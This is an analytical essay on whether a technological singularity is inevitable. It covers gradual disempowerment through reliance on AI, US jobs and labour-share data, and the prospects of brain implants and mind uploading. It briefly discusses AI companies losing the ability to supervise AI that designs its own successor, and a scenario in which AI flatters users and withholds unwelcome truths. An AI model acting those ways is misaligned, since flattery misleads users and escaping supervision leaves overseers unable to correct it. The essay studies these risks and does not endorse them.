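Altman and Kulveit expect many of the same changes but disagree about how much control people will keep. Altman points out that people found new work after the industrial revolution. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI might also do the new jobs. Nurses and actors may keep their jobs because people prefer humans in those roles, but few people have that preference for tax inspectors.

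In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when by default it would not be. Altman does set conditions, since he wants the industry to solve the alignment problem first and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in one person, company or country. He presents this as the best path but doesn't argue that it will happen by itself.

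He also writes that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is true of any quantity that doubles at regular intervals. If AI became twice as capable every year, people in any year could expect a thousandfold improvement over the next decade, and would remember the AI of a decade earlier as a thousand times weaker. The curve looks the same from every point, so people cannot judge how far along it they are by whether life still feels normal.

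### Whether reliance leads to an intelligence explosion

A gradual change can be a singularity in the core sense, because smooth exponential growth is enough if it is fast. However, relying on an AI doesn't make it more intelligent, so something else has to keep improving it. A tax office, for example, could use the same model for thirty years. Kulveit and colleagues' argument could therefore be entirely right even if AI never reaches superintelligence.

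One possibility is the "flywheel" Altman describes, in which the value that AI creates pays for more data centres. He also imagines robots that run mines and factories to build more robots, which then build more data centres. This would supply a great deal of computing power, but whether it led to an intelligence explosion would still depend on the returns to research.

Reliance on AI inside the AI companies has a more direct effect. A company might let AI write its code, then choose its experiments, then judge the results, until the AI was designing its own successor, even though no one had approved the overall change. Altman calls the present use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". The companies choose to begin this process, but they could gradually lose the ability to supervise the work, as the tax office lost its inspectors.

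Reliance might also make AI harder to stop, because shutting down data centres would also stop services that depend on AI, such as tax collection. But a ban on training stronger models would let those services keep the models they already use, so dependence on today's AI is a weak reason to think that nobody can stop superintelligence. The argument is stronger if existing models need constant replacement, for example because criminals keep finding ways to fool them, or if AI companies become powerful enough to block such a ban.

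Kulveit accepts that gradual disempowerment matters most if no rapid loss of control happens first. If an intelligence explosion were only two or three years away, most ministries would not have time to become as dependent on AI as the tax office. Gradual integration therefore better explains how people might lose control during a slow rise in machine intelligence than why a fast one would be unstoppable.

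### Who would lose power

The most detailed criticism of Kulveit and colleagues is a set of rough notes called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* by Tom Davidson, who also worked on the Forethought report about automated AI research. Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but he expects that people will, by default, own the companies and data centres. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to their human owners. If they do earn wages, competition between copies may push those wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving the systems nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

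Davidson thinks this could leave a small group of people with nearly all the power, but he doubts that everyone would lose it. He finds it hard to see how the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of AI companies would let themselves lose power. They are few enough to coordinate, and if engineers had solved the alignment problem, truthful AI advisers could warn them in advance. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

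Kulveit answered in the comments that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Another defender of the paper added that people who lose their savings can live on their wages if they can still work, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. Kulveit also doubted that people who formally hold power would keep it in practice. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king now has little say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. Similarly, an AI might faithfully serve a ministry without serving any particular person in it.

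A reader objected that British kings did not lose their power so quietly. Charles I was beheaded after fighting Parliament, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered his execution. This seems a fair point about the kings, but it doesn't show that officials would notice or resist when an AI took over their work.

One of the paper's co-authors suggested that powerful people might knowingly give up control, for example by accepting a deal that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years before an AI took over. Rivals might have to accept similar deals to keep up. Davidson replied that a person whose AI was aligned could hand over control to it without giving up their interests. When he tried to make the best case for gradual disempowerment himself, he found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, people come to prefer AI that flatters them and companies stop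 offering AI that tells unwelcome truths, so nobody gets a clear warning.

If Davidson is right that a few people would end up with power, the singularity would not be inevitable for them, because a small group can agree to stop more easily than eight billion people can. Everyone else would depend on that group's decision.

### Jobs, pay and productivity

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people are losing, for example by tracking how many major decisions AI makes in companies, or AI's share of national income. Official statistics don't yet separate AI's income from that of other capital, so the available evidence is indirect.

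In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, an American labour research organisation, and a group called RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005–2019 growth trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employers had stopped hiring, mostly without dismissing anyone. In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed.

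One would expect this if companies were starting to do what the tax office did. But the researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The estimated gap of 1.5 million jobs, between about 31.9 million actual jobs and 33.4 million expected ones, also depends on the trend they chose. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point more slowly each year after 2019 even without AI, the gap would shrink to about 0.4 million.

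Workers' share of American income has also fallen. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which they made up less than half. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits reached a record share.

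AI cannot have caused most of this decline, because the decline started too early. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) uses a different measure, covering only businesses outside farming, and shows labour's share falling from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. The share was already mostly between 54% and 57% from 2010 onwards, long before companies used chatbots. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr dated the start of the fall to 2001, in a speech described in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues, using another source, wrote that labour's share had stayed at around 60% for over a century, so they may have overestimated how stable it was before AI. The figures also don't show who controls the economy. A retired teacher whose pension fund owns shares receives some of the profits but has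 almost no say in how the companies use AI.

Productivity data show little sign that AI is replacing workers on a mass scale. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' November release, output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years. At that rate, output per hour would take 33 years to double. If AI were already doing a large part of the country's work, it should be growing much faster.

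But the figure doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because the 1.5 million missing jobs are only about 1% of American employment. Even if AI had replaced all of those workers without any loss of output, it would have raised productivity by about 1% in total, spread over several years. The national average also wouldn't show whether an office had become dependent on AI without becoming much more efficient.

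### Whether people could stop or go back

Jedlička's main objection is that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes only feedback that makes matters worse. In the paper, companies, states and culture push one another towards AI while the public remains mostly passive. He thinks history makes such passivity unlikely. English textile workers broke machines in the 1810s, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI. The people whose jobs AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the textile workers were.

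Jedlička calls a strong enough reaction a "social singularity", meaning a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity. People who believed the singularity was coming might then prevent it. This is the reverse of Fisher and Severini's worry that belief in AGI could help make it inevitable. Jedlička admits that nobody can predict when such a reaction would come or whether it would succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and a government that put down a revolt might end up stronger. People whose income depends on AI also have a reason to defend it.

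Strikes work because employers need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose this leverage as AI becomes able to replace their members. A union that waits until AI can do its members' jobs will therefore have much less leverage than one that acts earlier.

Liability can slow reliance on AI for a while. Suppose an AI saves a company $40 per case but makes a mistake costing $50,000 in one case out of a thousand, an average of $50 per case. The company will replace its staff with the AI unless it, rather than its customers, has to pay for these mistakes. But if the AI improves until it makes fewer mistakes than people do, liability gives the company a reason to replace them.

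Regulation can do more, because it can bind all the companies in a country. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing the income from AI. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more it costs them, and a country that gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind others. Jedlička answers that countries will handle AI differently. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government keeps tight control of its companies. These differences make it less likely that people everywhere will lose power in the same way. But they offer less protection against superintelligence, because only one country needs to build it.

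In September 2026, the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of AI. New York City banned elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students, Education Week reported that month. Each district made one decision for a very large number of classrooms, which no single teacher or parent could have done. The restrictions are evidence against the idea that many separate decisions to use AI always add up to a reliance nobody can reverse.

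Schools were an easy case, though, because they had used generative AI for only a few years and their teachers still knew how to teach without it. The announcements don't show how many students will obey, particularly at home, and they don't stop companies from training stronger models. A school district that had let its teachers go and relied on AI tutors for twenty years would find a ban much harder to carry out.

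Kulveit and colleagues believe it is still possible to intervene, though they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Intervening gets harder as reliance on AI grows, because strikers, voters and taxpayers have the most influence while employers and governments still need them.

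## Gradual integration: joining human minds to machines

An office that relies on AI may end up not needing its staff. Some writers expect people to avoid this by joining their minds to the machines, using more closely integrated tools, getting brain implants or even replacing the brain. They often call this the merger, and some of them think nobody can prevent it.

### Vinge, Kurzweil and Altman

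Vinge called the idea intelligence amplification, and thought it was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than AI alone. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in producing human minds, so building on them should be easier than working out what they are and then making machines that match them. He also thought intelligence amplification was happening without most of its developers noticing, because any improvement in people's access to information in some sense makes them more intelligent. In 1993 he guessed that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

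Kurzweil expects a much closer connection. He has predicted that in the 2030s tiny robots will travel through the bloodstream into the brain and link its outer layer to cloud computing, so that people could add thinking power much as companies now rent servers. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, describes the singularity as a complete merger of humans and machines. Communications of the ACM considers this unlikely, partly because Kurzweil assumes that intelligence is computable and that a new technology will be ready whenever an old one reaches its limits. Both objections concern his forecast of machine intelligence, so they would matter less if machines became intelligent enough anyway.

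Altman's *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, uses a much broader definition of merging. He wrote that the merge had started a few years earlier, since phones control what people do and search engines determine what they think. He said it could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. He thought it "probably cannot be stopped", because science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow. But he also called for worldwide coordination, so he evidently believed that people could influence how it happens. If friendship with a chatbot counts, the merger is certainly coming, but under that definition it need not make anyone more intelligent.

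### Four degrees of joining

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice is using a tool that they can put down and whose answers they can check. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that some tools become part of the user's mind. In their example, a man named Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address instead of recalling it. He always carries the notebook, consults it easily and trusts what it contains, so Clark and Chalmers counted its contents among his beliefs. A phone might meet these conditions for some people, but a chatbot meets them only if its user has stopped checking its answers.

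A brain implant connects a person to a machine more directly, by recording neurons' activity or stimulating them. Finally, artificial parts could take over the brain's work a few neurons at a time, or a computer could take it over all at once by running a scanned copy of the brain. Chalmers calls this uploading.

Chalmers measured superhuman intelligence against present human standards and counted minds with nonbiological parts as artificial. These include extended minds, such as that of Otto, who uses a notebook as his memory. By these definitions, a person with a good enough notebook could exceed the human range without surgery. But a superintelligent notebook would be just as superintelligent without Otto. Tools, extended minds and implants leave the brain largely unchanged, so a person combined with a machine can go far beyond the human range only if the machine does most of the thinking.

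Only replacing the brain could remove its limits, but a faithful copy of a brain would still think like a person. On faster hardware, it would be what Vinge called weakly superhuman. He doubted that speed was enough, and asked whether running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight. To become superintelligent, an uploaded person would also have to change how they think.

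### The argument from small steps

The case that the merger is inevitable runs roughly as follows:

1. Each step towards a closer connection with machines is small and attractive.
2. Enough people will therefore take each step.
3. The human part keeps adding value, so people joined to machines stay ahead of machines alone.
4. The steps add up to minds far more intelligent than people are today.

Some steps are large. People moved from desktop computers to phones without an operation, but a surgeon has to open the skull to put in a brain implant. A healthy person would want a large benefit in return. Regulators also have to allow the operation, so governments could stop or delay this kind of merger much more easily than they could stop people from using chatbots.

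The premise that the human part keeps adding value is even weaker. If machines do better without people, anyone who mainly wants results will leave people out. The small steps would then end with people being replaced, as the tax inspectors were, rather than merged with machines.

### What happened to human and computer teams

Vinge proposed letting teams of people and computers into chess tournaments, to find out whether a person could use a strong program "to get something even better". In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which he and his opponent could both consult computers. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters, apparently because they were better at managing their programs. People made strong chess programs stronger for a decade or two, but the programs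 kept improving, and a person who overrules the best of them today will usually choose a worse move.

Chess is unusually easy to automate because its rules define what counts as winning. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone looked at a wider range of work in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, an average combined result would be at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results.

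Combining people with AI was more promising when the people alone were better than the AI, and when the task was to create content, according to MIT Sloan. The first condition weakens the case for gradual integration, because people will be better than the AI less often as it improves.

The systems in these experiments are now very old, and people may also get better at working with AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that teams need to give people a chance to learn, including through feedback. It notes that a statistical combination of independent human and AI judgements often outperforms either alone. The problem may therefore lie partly in how people use an AI's advice, rather than in a lack of anything to contribute.

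Even if human and AI judgments were combined perfectly, the human contribution would lose its value as the AI became more accurate. Suppose a person and an AI estimate the same quantity, and their errors are independent and typically the same size. The best weighted average of their estimates has a typical error 29% smaller than either's alone. If the AI's errors are half the size of the person's, including the person reduces the AI's error by 11%. If the AI's errors are a tenth the size, the reduction is only 0.5%, which would seldom justify paying the person.

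Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, so people still contribute a great deal. But Chalmers expected people to become a bottleneck eventually, because biological processes are slow and the brain's structure may limit what it can understand. At some point, minds without a biological core should be both faster and more intelligent, so he thought brain enhancement would be at best a first stage of an intelligence explosion. If a person had to think for a month to design each new AI, each generation would take at least a month, and a rival that left the person out could get ahead.

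Some people might still want to merge with machines for their own sake, just as people still play chess. Someone might want a better memory even if every AI had a better one. Such motives could make merging popular, but they would not keep merged minds at the front of AI development.

### Brain implants in 2026

Neuralink, the implant company that Elon Musk founded, aims to help people with medical needs in the near term and to "unlock human potential in the long term", according to Barrow Neurological Institute's *PRIME Study Site Announcement*. Its trials so far have been medical. Reuters reported that Neuralink had 21 participants worldwide in January 2026, up from 12 in September 2025. Seven of them had their operations in London between October and December, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.

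By November 2026, Neuralink had more than 30 participants and permission from the American drug regulator, the FDA, for a trial called LINK. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company calls it the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface. A pivotal trial is meant to provide the main evidence for approving a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. The implant, which is still experimental, records brain activity through flexible threads, and software turns the user's intended movements into computer commands. If the number of users kept growing as fast as it did between September 2025 and November 2026, it would take about 13 years to reach a million.

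Researchers measure the speed of such devices in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, applied the same measure to human behaviour. A very good typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Small differences in how hard the typist hits the keys don't count, because they don't change the text. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in many other activities. One champion took about 5.5 seconds to memorise a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded, a rate of about 12 bits per second.

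Implants have already come close to this. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* cites a 2017 study in which three patients reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports Neuralink's own figures, in which one participant controlled a cursor at over 10 bits per second within his first week, slightly faster than most able-bodied people use a mouse. Others type at up to 40 words a minute, and the company is aiming for 140, the speed of conversation.

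| Connection or activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Implants in the 2017 study | 1.4–3.7 |
| Neuralink typing at 40 words a minute, by Zheng and Meister's method | about 3.3 |
| Typing by a very good typist | 10 |
| Neuralink cursor control, one participant | over 10 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speech | 39 |
| Vinge's example of a useful link for patients | 100 |
| Vinge's estimate for the optic nerve | about 1 million |
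| Zheng and Meister's estimate for the optic nerve | up to 100 million |

Vinge wrote that even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke patients. Paralysed people have found 10 bits per second useful. He also underestimated the optic nerve's data rate, although estimates still vary. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives about 10 million bits per second, a tenth of Zheng and Meister's upper figure.

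Enhancement may not depend on the capacity of the link. Meister told Scientific American that if Musk connected his brain to a computer, he would communicate with it no faster than by telephone. Angle, whose company Paradromics makes implants, writes in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that human perception and behaviour seem to stay below 50 bits per second. Paradromics reports over 200 bits per second for its own implant in *Think Fast*, but this is a benchmark of the device, not a rate at which a patient has communicated.

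*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes an objection to this limit by two neuroscientists, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. They argue that it applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which handles far more information. An implant might therefore help someone more with moving a robotic arm than with holding a conversation. But people who hope to keep up with AI in research need faster deliberate thought.

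*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains why adding electrodes to a brain implant may not keep making communication faster. Better recordings can make an implant faster and more reliable, especially for someone who cannot move. But the implant may also pick up words that its user is only considering, reading silently or trying to suppress. The user still has to choose what to express and confirm it, and these steps increasingly limit the speed as the device improves. Jiang grants that nobody has measured whether the brain contains a faster hidden stream of plans or meanings. If it does, implants could achieve more than people's behaviour suggests.

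Sending information into the brain is also difficult. Jiang doubts that a copy of one pianist's brain activity would let anyone else play, because the skill depends on the pianist's hands, hearing and years of correcting mistakes. He leaves open whether an implant could write facts into memory. Vinge wrote that putting a grid of receivers into an adult brain would not add a new high-speed path. He suggested giving the grid to animal embryos so that their brains could grow around it. Even if this worked in people, the first to benefit would need about twenty years to grow up and become researchers.

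### Whether a person survives replacement

People who think that replacing their brain would kill them have a good reason to refuse. Chalmers argued that they could survive. He imagined a man called Dave who has 1% of his brain replaced each month with silicon circuits that do exactly the same job. After 100 months, none of the original brain is left. It is hard to believe that any one month's change killed Dave, and if he survived every change, he survived the whole process.

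Chalmers makes a similar argument about consciousness. If Dave lost consciousness for good along the way, it either disappeared suddenly when one tiny part changed or faded while he behaved normally and insisted that nothing was different. Chalmers finds both very implausible.

One reply is that survival comes in degrees, so the operations destroy Dave little by little. But the matter in our brains changes over the years, and anyone who gives this reply has to explain why that doesn't gradually kill us too. Others think a person is a living organism and cannot outlive their brain.

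Copying a whole brain at once is harder to defend. If a computer ran a copy of Dave while he was still alive, most people would say Dave was the one with the body. It seems odd for the copy to become Dave just because the scan destroyed the original. Chalmers is unsure about this case and would hesitate before such an operation, but he would happily choose gradual uploading over an increasingly slow biological life. He also cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 38% leaned towards thinking a person would survive teletransportation, a similar case, and 31% towards thinking they would die.

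However, the argument about Dave covers only replacements that work exactly like the originals, which would leave him no more intelligent than before. A person who became superintelligent would have to change a great deal. Perhaps they could remain the same person, as a child does when growing up, but the change would be far larger. Vinge asked what fellow-feeling such a mind could have with the person it once was.

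Whether people merge with machines depends more on whether they believe they would survive the process than on which theory of survival is true. Chalmers predicts that most people would accept gradual uploading once they saw friends and relatives behave normally after it. That seems likely, but the first patients would have to decide without this reassurance.

### Whether people could refuse

Vinge worried that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". For people who were not amplified, he hoped at best for kind treatment, perhaps including the appearance of being in charge. Chalmers saw four possible outcomes for people living alongside superhuman AI: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He preferred integration, but people who accept it only to avoid the other three have little choice.

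By Olsaretti's standard, merging with machines could be voluntary if people had an acceptable alternative, such as living without an implant while keeping a secure income and access to public services. A worker who would lose their job by refusing an implant might have no acceptable alternative.

But this pressure might not last. If employers preferred workers with implants because those workers got more done, they would soon prefer AI with no workers at all, for the same reason that chess programs no longer need human partners. Competition would then push people to merge mainly where they compete only with one another, such as for elected office. Even then, voters could decide that candidates don't need implants.

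Some people would refuse on principle to join their minds to machines. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even the outcome Altman considers good would mean the end of the human species. If enough voters agreed, they could demand restrictions long before implants became normal.

### A route to the singularity or a response to it

Altman recommended the merge in 2017 mainly as protection. He thought that two species that both wanted to dominate the planet would come into conflict, so people and AI should be on the same team. Otherwise, people might be only the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly argues that people will need to fuse with machines to keep their grasp on the world. The Nation (2026) reports that Altman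 was more modest in May 2026, saying that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people".

These proposals for living with superhuman AI assume that it will come, so they cannot support the claim that the singularity is inevitable. They might make it more likely, though, if people who expect to merge with superintelligence become less afraid of building it.

Implants are too slow and too rare to start an intelligence explosion in the next few years. Uploaded people might start one, because they could run on fast computers and work on improving themselves, but Chalmers claimed only that people would be able to emulate a brain within centuries. AI companies will probably build superintelligence first unless somebody stops them. Tools are the only one of the four degrees of integration already speeding up AI research, and the AI is improving much faster than the people who use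 it.
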